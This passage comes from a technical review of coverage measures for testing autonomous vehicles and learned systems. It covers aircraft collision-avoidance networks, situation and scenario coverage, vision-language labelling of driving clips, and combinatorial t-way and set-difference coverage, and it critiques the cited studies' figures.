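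The altitude bound is sound as long as the intruder flies level. But the domain includes intruders that climb or descend at up to 3,200 feet per minute, and if both aircraft can change altitude, they can close the gap twice as fast. A gap of 1,000 feet with 10 seconds left could then still end in a collision, although the bound excludes it. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that the closing rate would then have to be the sum of both aircraft's rates.

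The direction rule has the same weakness. Suppose the intruder is 300 feet above and descending at 2,000 feet per minute, while the pilot's aircraft descends at 500. The rule classifies the two aircraft as moving apart, but they reach the same altitude in 12 seconds.

Even with a level intruder, the direction rule is hard to defend because it assumes that the aircraft will continue as they are, while the test is meant to find out whether the system might wrongly tell the pilot to change direction. For example, the rule excludes as non-critical the cell in which the pilot is 200 feet below the intruder and descending at 500 feet per minute, with 11 seconds left. But if the system advises a climb at 1,500 feet per minute and the pilot responds with an acceleration of a quarter of g, the two aircraft will be at almost the same altitude when they meet.

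The previous advisory matters even more. Julian and Kochenderfer trained a separate network for each of its nine values, so a single test in a merged cell exercises one network and leaves the other eight untested at that point. The previous advisory also determines which advisories may follow, as *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (2019) explains. It affects where the aircraft go as well, because in the model used in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021), the pilot's aircraft is still following the previous advisory when the next one arrives.

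Direct evidence shows that these differences affect safety. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) checked mathematically whether the VerticalCAS networks always stay within a control strategy that others had already proved safe. For level-flying intruders, they examined eight of the nine previous advisories, leaving out "clear of conflict". The networks were safe after "do not climb" and "do not descend". The networks used after the other six advisories each had between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of unsafe advice. In one case, the system told the pilot to climb and then to descend, which led to a near collision six seconds later.

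When Teuber and colleagues let the intruder climb or descend, they found unsafe advice even from the two networks that had been safe before.

Julian and Kochenderfer had earlier proved a set of VerticalCAS networks safe, but they assumed a level intruder and a narrower range of pilot responses, and followed encounters from the moment the system starts to give advice. When they allowed the pilot a three-second delay, near collisions became possible because the networks kept reversing their advice. Preventing repeated reversals solved the problem. This again suggests that testers need to know the previous advisory.

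So the claim that no safety-relevant combination was lost does not hold for the domain as listed. The study would be better if it explicitly restricted the domain to level-flying intruders, kept all nine previous advisories and dropped the direction rule. That would leave 152,832 × 9 = 1,375,488 cells, 18 times as many as Stefani and colleagues required. Their study is a proof of concept, and its sequence of steps is still useful. But an applicant who copied its reductions could reach 100 percent coverage and still miss most of the faults that Teuber and colleagues found.

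Computing time did not justify dropping the two variables either. Christensen and colleagues kept both for their version of the system, with 4,053,465 grid points for each of nine networks. They compared the advisory at every point with a table of correct answers. The networks were right at 97.77 percent of points on average, and a lookup table stored the correct advisory for the rest. At the speed they report, evaluating all 36.5 million points across the nine networks would take about half an hour on one desktop processor. This method works because the inputs are a few numbers and somebody has already computed the correct answers. It checks only single advisories at grid points, not whole encounters or the values between points. They estimate that a grid for the full real-world system would have around 130 million points per network for vertical advice, and 1.2 billion for the horizontal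 equivalent.

### Splitting the domain into smaller ones

A team can fix most of the conditions and thoroughly test a small part of the domain, called a micro-ODD, instead of thinning out one huge grid. The idea comes from the car industry. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) describes it as a way to put useful limits on safety-relevant parameters and tie each part to its own validation tests.

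Schäfer and Cichon (2025), in *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes*, tried this with a simulated shunting locomotive at a freight yard in Munich. They fixed the weather as sunny and calm, the time as between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m., and the task as driving from one particular track to another. They then split the route into four sections, starting a new one wherever the track layout became more complex, such as at a set of points. The obstacles were plain cubes with edges from 0.5 metres, the size of the smallest object the locomotive must recognise, to 3 metres, roughly the size of a freight wagon.

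This gave eight variations of the scenario, each with seven cube sizes including "no cube", or 56 test runs. These runs were enough to reveal several faults. The locomotive detected small cubes reliably but began to miss cubes at a size of about 2 metres, because its software failed to group the laser points from larger objects. It stopped for cubes on a neighbouring track because its digital map described 1.5 kilometres of curving track with only 27 points. With no obstacle, it drove past its destination because nobody had programmed it to stop there.

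The cubes are meant to represent obstacles of any kind, since no list of possible obstacles is ever complete. Schäfer and Cichon argue that the locomotive only needs to detect whether something is in its path, not identify it. This is reasonable for a system that measures distance with lasers and does not classify objects. But it assumes that the locomotive detects a person or a fallen branch as well as it detects a solid cube of similar size, which is the uniformity hypothesis applied to shapes. A few runs with thin or dark objects would test this assumption.

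The shuttle team could start with a dry, two-lane street without junctions, in full daylight with no rain and clear visibility. That fixes six attributes and leaves 4⁴ = 256 cells, which would take a little over four hours to test at one minute each. The whole domain contains 4⁶ = 4,096 such parts, so splitting it does not reduce the total of about a million cells, but it lets the team begin before testing them all. The team could ask for approval to run on dry days first and add wet roads later, provided that the shuttle can recognise rain and stop safely. It would also need to test the change from dry to wet, because neither part covers a shower that starts mid-journey.

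## Counting the situations a system has met

A filled cell shows that certain conditions were present during a test, but not that the system had to respond to them. The shuttle can fill the cell for a cyclist at a wet crossroads even if the cyclist waits at the kerb and never enters its path. Situation coverage, which Alexander and colleagues proposed in 2015, can also count interactions between a system and its surroundings.

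How objects are arranged matters as well as which objects are present. Proma and Alexander (2023) describe a courier robot that recognises two people but not the pane of glass between them. It might mistake the glass for a gap and drive into it. The shuttle's table would record only that pedestrians were nearby, in a cell that earlier drives had probably filled.

### What is on the map and what happens in the run

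Macro coverage counts what the map and the mission contain. If the map has a roundabout and a lorry drives somewhere on the map, both count as covered. Micro coverage counts the interactions that occur during the run, such as following a car at a fixed distance or meeting a lorry head-on.

Macro coverage is easy to plan because a tester who needs a roundabout can add one. For micro coverage, the tester has to predict from the starting conditions how everyone will move. If the shuttle brakes for a pedestrian at the first junction, it may reach the second after the lorry has left, and the planned encounter never happens. Sometimes the map makes an encounter almost certain, for instance when a parked car blocks the only lane to the destination. Testers can then use macro coverage to approximate micro coverage.

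### Fifteen junctions and four road users

Alexander and colleagues work through an example with a simulated car. Roads can leave a junction in four directions (north, east, south and west), and each road is either there or not. Excluding the case with no roads leaves 2⁴ − 1 = 15 shapes: four dead ends, six bends and straight roads, four T-junctions and one crossroads. This loses some detail, because a road at any other angle counts as pointing in the nearest of the four directions. For real use they would want at least eight directions, and eight would give 255 shapes.

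The car must also interact with four types of road user: cars, bicycles, lorries and pedestrians. An interaction is an encounter in which the car has to act to avoid breaking a traffic rule, for example by changing course to avoid a collision. If the car only has to meet each shape of junction once and each type of road user once, the list has 15 + 4 = 19 items. Alexander and colleagues doubt that this is much use, so they require every type of road user at every shape of junction, which gives 15 × 4 = 60 encounters.

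The score depends on when testers tick the boxes. Before the run, they can check little more than whether a junction shape and a type of road user are on the same map. One map with all fifteen shapes and all four types would then score 60 out of 60. If testers score the run itself, they tick a box only after the car has entered a junction of that shape and interacted with that type of road user there. This is a much better measure, but it needs software that can detect an interaction, which may be difficult to write.

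Even sixty real encounters can fail to reveal a fault. Suppose the car assumes that lorries turn as quickly and tightly as other cars. It might start its turn too early and hit the lorry's rear wheels as they swing out, but only if the two arrive from particular directions, which the sixty boxes do not record. Recording them would turn one box into 108 at a crossroads without U-turns, because the car can take 12 paths and a lorry from one of the other three roads can take 9.

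### Generating situations to fill the grid

Testers can automate the search for missing situations. A simple loop works like this:

1. Generate a starting situation, with a map, weather, road users and a destination.
2. Find the cell it belongs to.
3. If the cell is empty, run the test, check for failures and mark the cell.
4. If the cell is already full, discard the situation and generate another.
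5. Stop when the grid is full or the budget runs out.

If all 60 encounters are equally likely, the generator must produce about 281 situations on average to cover every one, but the simulator runs only 60 of them. This saves a lot of time when simulation is slow and generation is fast. However, the loop leaves only one test per cell, which is enough only if the uniformity hypothesis holds. Alexander and colleagues suggest that testers might want ten different runs per cell.

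The loop also requires the tester to know the cell before the run. For micro coverage, the tester often learns only afterwards whether the encounter took place. If one in three planned encounters takes place, filling 60 cells will take about 180 runs.

Random generators also produce some situations far less often than others. If an encounter comes up once in 10,000 tries, making the generator pick rarely used bins more often is more efficient than waiting. Tahir and Alexander (2021), in *Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based Verification and Validation Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, do this in the driving simulator CARLA. A car with a camera approaches a T-junction, and the software places a second car so that their paths conflict. This makes an encounter much easier to plan. The two cars' starting points and destinations give 12 types of encounter, and eight conditions, such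 as fog density and road friction, have six bins each. The software counts how often it has used each bin and is more likely to pick those with lower counts.

Spreading 100 runs evenly across the bins gives each type of encounter about eight runs. Random generation tested the types so unevenly that some had a failure rate of 100 percent from very few runs, which is hard to interpret. Tahir and Alexander conclude that even coverage makes the failure rates more reliable, although it exposed about as many seeded faults as random generation did.

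But their software counts the bins of each attribute separately. The attributes have 12 + 8 × 6 = 60 bins and 12 × 6⁸ = 20,155,392 combinations of bins, so 100 runs can fill every bin and still cover at most 0.0005 percent of the combinations.

Proma et al. made the grid for their drone in a mine small enough to fill by keeping only five attributes with two values each: whether the mission includes a corner, whether there is an obstacle on the path, whether a waypoint lies near a wall, whether the mine is lit or completely dark, and whether a person is present. That gives 2⁵ = 32 cells. SCALOFT starts with an empty grid, generates a situation at random, marks its cell and simulates the flight. It checks that the drone avoids collisions and slows down when it detects a person within a set distance. It logs every violation and repeats the process until it reaches a stopping condition. Proma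 et al. do not mention discarding repeats. If repeats are simulated and all cells are equally likely, filling the grid would take about 130 flights on average.

In total darkness, the drone used its depth camera to fly a short way and turn a corner before it hit a bar. Testing two light levels was enough to reveal this failure, but not to find how dark the mine has to be before the drone fails. Proma et al. define coverage as the number of situations tested divided by the number generated, although their log also records how many are possible. If SCALOFT generated and tested eight different situations, coverage would be 100 percent by this definition, but only 25 percent of the 32 possible situations would have been tested.

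### Sorting recorded drives with rules

The situations in an ordinary recorded drive are unplanned, so engineers have to identify them afterwards. Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues (2023) do this with logical rules in *Tree-Based Scenario Classification*. They cut each recording into segments, for example one for each road, and use the rules to check which features each segment has. A segment has a crossing pedestrian, for instance, if at some moment a pedestrian is in the vehicle's lane and no more than 10 metres ahead. A rule can also require a condition to hold for most of a segment, which helps with noisy recordings.

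The features form a tree that determines which can occur together. For example, a car at a T-junction turns left or goes straight, with or without oncoming traffic, and with or without a pedestrian crossing. That gives 2³ = 8 classes, so one recorded left turn covers 12.5 percent of them.

The full tree for city driving has three branches. On a multi-lane road, the car keeps or changes lane, faces a red light or doesn't, and can have any combination of four interactions with other road users, such as overtaking. That makes 2 × 2 × 2⁴ = 64 classes. Single-lane roads add 4 × 2³ = 32, and junctions add 3 × 2³ = 24. Multiplying the total of 120 by two times of day, three traffic densities and seven kinds of weather gives 5,040 classes.

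In *Validating Behavioral Requirements, Conditions, and Rules of Autonomous Systems with Scenario-Based Testing*, Schallau and Naujokat (2022) report how many of these situations occurred in 100 five-minute simulations, each with 200 cars and 30 pedestrians. They treated each car in turn as the vehicle under test, which produced 113,767 segments.

| Features counted | Possible classes | Observed | Coverage |
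|---|---|---|---|
| Road type, signs, signals and manoeuvre | 11 | 11 | 100% |
| Time of day, weather and traffic density | 42 | 41 | 97.6% |
| Traffic density and interactions | 96 | 70 | 72.9% |
| Road type, signs, signals, manoeuvre, traffic density and interactions | 360 | 175 | 48.6% |
| Whole tree | 5,040 | 1,338 | 26.5% |

The same recordings therefore give a figure of 100 percent or 26.5 percent, depending on how much of the tree the engineers count. The lower figure is hard to interpret because some of the 3,702 missing classes cannot occur. To find out why classes are missing, Schallau and Naujokat list pairs of features that never appeared together. An engineer can judge one pair much more easily than all the missing classes it accounts for. For example, if no car ever overtook while facing a red light, that pair would account for 672 missing classes.

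A simulator also provides the exact position of every road user. On real roads, sensors miss pedestrians and measure distances inaccurately, so the 10-metre rule will sometimes give the wrong result. Schallau and Naujokat say they still have to test the method on data from real roads.

### Scene graphs and reachable space

A scene graph can record a cyclist hidden behind a lorry, which the shuttle's table could not. *Scene Graph-based Driving Scenario Extraction for Automotive Egocentric Datasets* (2026) defines the graph's nodes as objects and its edges as spatial relations between them. One edge would show that the cyclist is behind the lorry, and another that the lorry is ahead of the shuttle. In *S3C*, Woodlief, Toledo and colleagues (2024) turn sensor data into such graphs and use them to measure coverage, counting scenes with the same objects in the same arrangement as one class.

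The drawback is the number of possible graphs. Even if the shuttle team recognised only eight positions around the vehicle, each empty or holding one of four types of road user, there would be 5⁸ = 390,625 arrangements. Many would be impossible or unimportant, and nobody could review them all by hand.

Engineers can instead search the graphs for a short list of patterns. Braat, Buermann and colleagues (2025), in *What Did I Learn?*, searched recordings from Boston and Singapore for nine patterns, such as entering a roundabout or approaching a pedestrian crossing. They found none of the patterns in 1,618 of the 72,480 Boston scenes and 5,457 of the 179,144 Singapore scenes. In one unmatched scene, the car seems to have been in a car park, which the list didn't cover. Counting unmatched scenes helps show where the list is incomplete, at least for places the vehicle has been.

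Braat and colleagues also give partial credit for rare situations. If a situation occurs c times and the team wants at least n examples, its coverage is min(n, c)/n. Choosing n is difficult because neighbouring scenes are nearly identical. The Singapore data contain 508 roundabout scenes, but they are half a second apart, so they cover only about four minutes of driving.

They then combined coverage with a measure of each scene's complexity and compared the result with the errors of a route-planning network trained on the Singapore data and tested in Boston. The correlation was about −0.1, meaning errors tended to be slightly smaller in more familiar and simpler scenes. The score explained only about 1 percent of the variation in errors, so nine patterns are evidently too few to predict where this planner will fail.

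*PhysCov* (Hildebrandt, von Stein and Elbaum, 2023) uses the vehicle's movement to determine which parts of a scene matter. It calculates the space the vehicle could physically reach, given its state and dynamics, then combines this with the sensor readings and reduces the result to a simple geometric shape. Each new shape counts as new coverage. At a steady 30 km/h, for example, the shuttle travels nearly 17 metres in two seconds, so a van parked 10 metres ahead is within its reach. At 5 km/h it travels less than 3 metres, so the van does not affect the shape.

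This method needs no list of object types, which avoids the problem of the missing car park. But it could count a post and a pedestrian of similar outline as the same obstacle, although only the pedestrian might step into the road. In tests with two vehicles on two simulators, Hildebrandt and colleagues found that test suites with higher PhysCov scores tended to produce more crashes.

### Labels from a vision-language model

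Writing a rule for every situation takes time, and language models offer a more flexible way to search recordings. *Argoverse 2*, a public collection of driving data, now has a benchmark of 10,000 plain-language queries for testing such searches, according to *Technical Report for Argoverse2 Scenario Mining Challenges on Iterative Error Correction* (2025).

*SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) uses a vision-language model, which processes both images and text, to label recordings with types of conflict. The types come from SHRP2, a large American study of human drivers, and include rear-end near-collisions, head-on approaches and turning across another vehicle's path. *SCOUT* gives the total as 95, although the numbers in its table add up to 96. Yildiz and colleagues tested 68 types, all involving other traffic, and left out groups such as a single vehicle running off the road.

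The pipeline begins with 90,000 clips of 5 to 15 seconds from a fleet of automated vehicles. A mostly automated tool designed by experts labelled 10,000 of them. Yildiz and colleagues used 8,000 of these to adapt the vision-language model Gemma-3-12B, which receives a few frames from each clip and outputs yes or no for each conflict type. The adapted model labelled the other 80,000 clips. A much smaller network, SCOUT, learned from that model's labels to make the same judgements using data the vehicle's perception software had already computed.

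They tested both models on the 2,000 labelled clips they had held back:

| | Vision-language model | SCOUT |
|---|---|---|
| Precision (share of reported conflicts that are correct) | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Recall (share of actual conflicts that the model reports) | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| F1 score (combines the two) | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Time per clip | 69.4 seconds | 7.3 seconds |

A person needs 10 to 15 minutes per clip, so labelling all 90,000 by hand would take at least 15,000 hours. SCOUT could do it in about eight days on one graphics card.

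The accuracy figures are less reliable than they look. Yildiz and colleagues call the reference labels human, but these came mainly from the automated tool, so the scores measure agreement with that tool. They also report that the vision-language model got every label right in 76.2 percent of clips, yet agreed on only 84.5 percent of individual labels. If the second figure covered all 68 types, each clip with a mistake would contain about 44 wrong labels on average. They may have calculated that figure another way.

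Label errors affect coverage more than they affect most statistics, because a single false label can fill an empty cell. Suppose a conflict type never occurs in the 90,000 clips, but the model wrongly reports it once in every 10,000 clips. The team will see about nine false examples and count the type as covered. Collecting more data makes this worse, since each extra clip could get a false label.

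Missed conflicts usually do less harm. If a type of conflict occurs in 20 clips, a model with a recall of 0.79 will almost certainly find at least one of them. If it occurs in only one clip, the model has a 21 percent chance of missing it, and the team will then report a gap that doesn't exist.

The total count can be nearly right even when many labels are wrong, because false reports and missed conflicts offset each other. At SCOUT's average precision and recall, 1,000 reported conflicts would include 820 real ones and 180 false ones. SCOUT would miss about 218 others, so the clips would actually contain about 1,038 conflicts. A team should therefore have people check some clips of each type before counting that type as covered. Checking ten clips for each of the 68 types would take 113 to 170 hours, which is feasible.

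### What Nuro reports

SCOUT's clips came from Nuro, a Californian company that develops self-driving software and employs four of the paper's five authors. In a job advertisement, *Senior/Staff Systems Engineer* (2025), Nuro mentions a scenario coverage programme that divides a hierarchical space of scenarios into parts. Nuro also asks for statistical models for drawing conclusions from test data, whether or not it sampled the data at random.

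Bonny, Yildiz and Roy-Singh (2026) show in *Scenario Coverage* how Nuro can fill a gap without waiting to meet the missing situation on the road, by using software to generate a synthetic scene from a written description. Nuro also adds synthetic elements to road recordings in its simulations. It still collects real data, and it wanted more complex driving on its second tour of American roads because it considered coverage alone insufficient.

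A synthetic scene is weaker evidence than a recorded one. If the shuttle brakes for a generated cyclist in generated snow, the team learns something about the shuttle's planning, but it must still show that real snow affects the camera in the same way. The team should report recorded and synthetic coverage separately so an assessor can see which cells depend on the simulator.

### Full coverage from easy tests

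Alexander and colleagues point out that a test suite can satisfy their measure by including every required element in tests that are otherwise undemanding. Automatic generation makes this more likely, because software designed only to satisfy the measure may do so in the easiest way. It is much harder to tell when a situation has been tested thoroughly enough than when a requirement has, because the test of a requirement ends once the tester has triggered it and observed the result.

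More difficult tests can cover fewer situations. In *Assessing Behaviour Coverage in a Multi-Agent System Simulation for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, Franco-Vivo (2025) placed one to five simulated pedestrians beside a straight road as an automated car approached. Some moved at random, while others used the car's position to decide when to cross. Each test ended once a pedestrian had stepped into the car's path while the car could still avoid a collision. When there were few pedestrians, those that used the car's position achieved lower situation coverage, because they forced a reaction sooner and the test ended before many situations had arisen. A team that judged these tests by coverage alone would therefore prefer the pedestrians that moved at random.

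Micro coverage helps because it requires certain interactions to occur. Alexander and colleagues also recommend combining situation coverage with other criteria. They think situation coverage may be most valuable as a check on tests that people designed for other reasons.

The shuttle team could count only demanding encounters with cyclists, but it would have to define "demanding" carefully. If an encounter counted only when the shuttle braked or steered, one in which the shuttle never noticed the cyclist would leave the cell empty, even though that is the most important failure. A better rule is to count an encounter if the shuttle and the cyclist would have collided, or nearly collided, had neither reacted.

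## Covering combinations of conditions

Even with a good rule for counting encounters, the shuttle team cannot fill a million cells. It can still test every combination of two or three attributes, because each test covers many of them. A drive on snow at night near a cyclist covers snow at night, snow with a cyclist, and a cyclist at night. Software testers call this approach combinatorial testing.

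Its basic measure is t-way coverage, the share of all valid combinations of values of any t attributes that appear in the data. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, write it as

CCₜ(D) = |Dₜ| / |Uₜ|,

where Dₜ is the set of t-way combinations in the data D, and Uₜ is the set of all valid ones. With k attributes of v values each and no exclusions, Uₜ has C(k, t) × vᵗ members, where C(k, t) = k! / (t! (k − t)!) is the number of ways to choose t attributes from k. A single test covers C(k, t) of them. For the shuttle, this gives:

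| | Pairs | Triples | Cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total number | 45 × 16 = 720 | 120 × 64 = 7,680 | 1,048,576 |
| Covered by one test | 45 | 120 | 1 |
| Covered by 50 random tests, on average | 96% | 54% | 0.005% |

The last row assumes that every bin is equally likely. A random test then contains any given pair with probability 1/16, so 50 tests all miss it with probability (15/16)⁵⁰, or about 4 percent. For a triple, the probability of missing it is (63/64)⁵⁰, or about 46 percent.

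### Reading the three percentages

If the shuttle always fails when there is snow and a cyclist, whatever the other conditions, fifty random tests have a 96 percent chance of exposing the fault. If there are ten such faults, each in a different pair, the chance of exposing all ten is only about two in three. A fault that also requires darkness depends on a triple. The tests have roughly an even chance of finding it, and they leave about 3,500 triples untried. The cell figure shows how little of the full grid the team has visited, but it is a poor guide to whether the tests will find faults that depend on only two or three conditions.

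Ordinary driving covers far fewer pairs of conditions than random tests do. If it snows in 1 percent of drives and the nearest road user is a cyclist in a quarter of them, 50 drives have a 12 percent chance of including one with both. A team that wants tests spread evenly across conditions will usually have to arrange them on a track or in a simulator.

Definitions of pair coverage also vary. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the American standards institute NIST, describes a stricter measure that counts a pair of attributes as covered only if all combinations of their values appear. By that measure, the same 50 tests cover about half of the shuttle's 45 attribute pairs, not 96 percent. *WM-Cov* (2026), which measures coverage in driving simulation, takes a weighted average of single-attribute and pairwise coverage. With equal weights and all pairs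 counted, the four drives that filled every bin of the shuttle's table would score 62.5 percent, although they miss three-quarters of the value pairs. Reporting the two figures separately is clearer.

### Building a pairwise array by hand

A covering array is a table of tests in which every combination of values of any t attributes appears at least once. To build a small one for t = 2, take three attributes with two values each, and start by writing down the four combinations of light and road surface:

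| Test | Light | Surface | Road user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | daylight | dry | pedestrian |
| 2 | daylight | snow | cyclist |
| 3 | night | dry | cyclist |
| 4 | night | snow | pedestrian |

The choice of road user in test 1 determines the rest of the third column. If test 1 has a pedestrian, test 2 must have a cyclist so that daylight occurs with both road users, and test 3 must have one so that a dry road does too. Test 4 must then have a pedestrian, because night and snow have each occurred only with a cyclist. The four tests cover all 12 pairs exactly once. Covering every triple would take eight tests, so these four miss half of the triples, including a cyclist on snow at night.

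For larger problems, engineers use software such as NIST's free tool ACTS. Kuhn and colleagues list the sizes of its arrays for ten attributes of four values, which is exactly the shuttle's table:

| | Pairs | Triples | Four-way combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests in the array | 30 | 151 | 657 |
| Coverage by as many random tests | 86% | 90% | 93% |
| Random tests needed for full coverage | 145 | 914 | 2,256 |

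The figures in the last row are approximate, since a direct calculation gives averages of about 110, 600 and 2,900. Either way, random testing needs several times as many tests to cover the last few combinations.

The size of an array grows roughly as vᵗ log k, so adding attributes requires far fewer extra tests than adding bins. If the shuttle team doubled its attributes to twenty, the number of cells would rise to over a trillion, but the pairwise array would grow only from 30 tests to 37. If it kept ten attributes and doubled the bins to eight each, it would need 117 tests. A team that covers pairs can therefore add low sun and a dirty lens to its list with few extra tests.

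A compact array of 30 tests can cover at most 47 percent of the triples, fewer than the 50 random tests cover on average.

### How many conditions trigger a failure?

Covering pairs or triples is worthwhile only if most failures depend on few conditions. In 2004, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, examined 329 error reports from a NASA scientific data system and counted how many conditions had to hold together to trigger each failure. They compared the results with earlier studies of other software. The 2010 guide gives these cumulative percentages for six systems:

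| System | One condition | Up to two | Up to three | Up to four | Up to five | Up to six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66% | 97% | 99% | 100% | | |
| Web browser | 29% | 76% | 95% | 97% | 99% | 100% |
| Web server | 42% | 70% | 89% | 96% | 96% | 100% |
| NASA data system | 68% | 93% | 98% | 100% | | |
| Network security | 17% | 62% | 87% | 98% | 100% | |
| TCAS (aircraft collision avoidance) | not reported | 53% | 74% | 89% | 100% | |

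The TCAS study used seeded faults, while the others used naturally occurring faults. No failure needed more than six conditions. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* therefore calls tests of all four-way to six-way combinations "effectively exhaustive", but adds that they may not find every defect.

The evidence is incomplete. Only 109 of the 342 medical device recalls contained enough information to count the conditions. The studies also include only failures that somebody noticed and reported, and a failure that needs eight conditions at once is less likely to be among them. In their 2004 paper, Kuhn and colleagues limit the argument to software whose inputs have a few discrete values and whose behaviour does not depend on complex sequences of events. The shuttle meets neither requirement. Many of its attributes are continuous, and its behaviour can depend on the order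 of events. For example, it may lose track of a cyclist who disappears behind a lorry and then reappears.

### One example per pair proves little about a learned system

One possible explanation for the pattern is that programs contain few complicated branches. The 2010 guide counts 7,685 branching conditions in aircraft software, of which 74 percent involve one variable and 98 percent involve at most three. A neural network has no such branches, so there is less reason to expect the same pattern in the shuttle's perception.

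Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) also point out that many conventional faults are deterministic, so a test set needs to contain the triggering combination only once. A learned model, however, depends on how often each combination appeared in training, and a single example may have no effect. In a pilot study on one data set, they varied how unevenly the training data covered the combinations. Performance sometimes fell and sometimes rose as the data became more uneven, and adding more data did not always help.

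Tests can also include every pair but repeat each one too few times to reveal failures. If the shuttle fails one time in ten under a pair of conditions, engineers need 22 tests of that pair, the same number as for a cell, to have a 90 percent chance of seeing a failure. In the 30-test array, each pair appears only about twice on average. Engineers can require every pair to appear at least 22 times, but the array then needs at least 22 × 16 = 352 tests.

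Another option is to estimate a success rate for each combination. *TestifAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) does this for image and text classifiers. If a model is right on 90 percent of blurred images and 80 percent of rescaled ones, and the two changes act independently, it should be right on 72 percent of images with both. A clearly different result shows that the changes interact. Arif and colleagues trained a second model on tests with one or two changes and used it to predict the results of tests with three or four. Its error in estimating average robustness was below 7 percent. Testing pairs of changes may therefore provide most of the information about average accuracy, but a small average error can hide a combination on which the model performs very badly.

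Individual failures are harder to find. In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) tested models that answer questions about photographs. They altered the image in five ways and the wording of the question in five, each at four strengths, giving 400 joint conditions per question. Two Qwen models failed under at least one joint condition on 26 to 29 percent of the questions for which they had passed every single-change test, although they failed fewer than 0.6 percent of the joint tests on these questions. In one case, slight blur and a few misread characters changed the answer from black to brown only when combined.

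Wan and Wang then treated the type and strength of each change as four attributes and built pairwise arrays of 25 tests. These exposed only 53 to 57 percent of the vulnerable questions. Starting with the strongest changes exposed 65 to 68 percent, and using an order learned from other models' failures exposed about 80 percent, also with 25 tests. They ran their arrays on every question, so a shuttle team that tests each pair in just one or two scenes would have weaker evidence.

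A joint grid of several properties is still the safest choice, since nobody knows beforehand which single property will work best. *Training-Free Metrics for Synthetic Object Detection Data* (2026) compares how well different properties of a training set predict an object detector's performance. Object count worked best in one comparison and object class in another, while a joint grid of three properties worked best on two collections, including the driving images of NuImages.

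### Combinations missing from the training data

Set-difference coverage compares two data sets directly. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) proposed it as a way to predict how well a model will work on new data. If T is the operating data and S the training data, it is

SDCCₜ(T, S) = |Tₜ \ Sₜ| / |Tₜ|,

the share of combinations in the operating data that are absent from the training data. Despite the name, lower is better. If the shuttle meets 600 different pairs in service and 60 of them are missing from its training data, the result is 10 percent. The team doesn't need a list of valid combinations to calculate this, but the result covers only conditions the shuttle has already met.

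The first example, whose figures come from Kuhn's *Assured Autonomy*, concerned models that detect aeroplanes in satellite images of California. There were 21,151 images from the south and 10,849 from the north, described by 12 features with three bins each. The model trained on the south did worse in the north, but the model trained on the north did not do worse in the south, despite having about half as much training data. Of the pairs of feature values in the northern images, 12 percent were missing from the southern images, while only 2 percent of the southern pairs were missing from the northern images. *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*, by Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues, concludes that set-difference coverage could have predicted this result. That may be so, but one example is weak evidence, because a random guess at the direction would have had a 50 percent chance of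 being right.

Cody and colleagues ran a larger test with handwritten digits. They trained a network on upright digits and tested it on rotated ones. Each image had four attributes: the digit, whether its shape contains a closed loop, how dark the image is, and its position in another network's learned map of the images.

| Rotation | Accuracy | Test pairs missing from training data | Training pairs missing from test data | Accuracy, covered images | Accuracy, uncovered images |
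|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 95% | 7% | 4% | 96% | 81% |
| 30° | 75% | 5% | 6% | 76% | 51% |
| 45° | 44% | 10% | 9% | 49% | 18% |
| 60° | 27% | 7% | 15% | 31% | 10% |
| 75° | 20% | 7% | 25% | 24% | 9% |
| 90° | 17% | 9% | 28% | 21% | 9% |

An image counts as uncovered if at least one of its six pairs is missing from the training data. The network did much worse on uncovered images at every angle, so missing pairs can help a team find difficult test cases. But the network also misread 79 percent of covered images at 90 degrees.

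As a single figure for the whole data set, the measure was a poor guide to accuracy in the direction that matters to an operator, the share of test pairs missing from training. That share was 7 percent at rotations of both 15 and 75 degrees, while accuracy fell from 95 to 20 percent. Only the reverse measure, the share of training pairs missing from the test data, rose steadily as accuracy fell, and that relationship disappeared when Cody and colleagues left out the learned map, because the other attributes barely change when a digit is rotated. Set-difference coverage may be just as uninformative for the shuttle team if their table lacks the attribute that causes the errors.

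Teams can test which image attributes matter by withholding chosen values of one attribute at a time from training. In a talk, Lanus, Lee and Freeman (2024) describe an experiment that did this for aeroplane detection. It made a clear difference when the attribute was landscape type or hour of day, but not when it was the satellite's viewing angle.

Missing combinations can also guide data collection, with mixed results. Lanus and colleagues report that retraining on a few images chosen this way worked better than retraining on the same number of random images. In the digit study, however, training on uncovered images alone brought no improvement. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (Katragadda, Cody and colleagues, 2023) combines missing combinations with the model's uncertainty to choose which data to label. This method came first in six trials, while an established method that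 picks the examples on which several models disagree came first in seven.

### Can metric learning make the measure more reliable?

Combinatorial coverage in machine learning has drawn two main criticisms. According to Cody and colleagues, Li and colleagues objected that most possible combinations of a network's inputs or internal states are unnatural, so covering them is of little use. Set-difference coverage largely avoids this problem by counting only combinations in real data. The second criticism is that the usefulness of combinatorial coverage varies greatly from one data set to another. Cody and Freeman (2023), in *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error*, tried to solve this with metric learning, which transforms data so that examples of the same class lie closer together and examples of different classes lie further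 apart.

They trained three kinds of classifier on six public data sets, including ones on wine, rice grains and breast cancer. They then compared the training data with the test examples each classifier got right, and separately with those it got wrong. A larger difference between the two results was meant to indicate that coverage is a better predictor of errors. For each data set they compared pairs, triples and four-way combinations, 18 cases in all. Metric learning increased the difference in ten cases, had no significant effect in five, and reduced the difference in the other three, all on the rice data.

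This support is weaker than it seems because Cody and Freeman tried three metric-learning methods and counted the best one in each case. They also fitted the methods to all the data, including the test labels.

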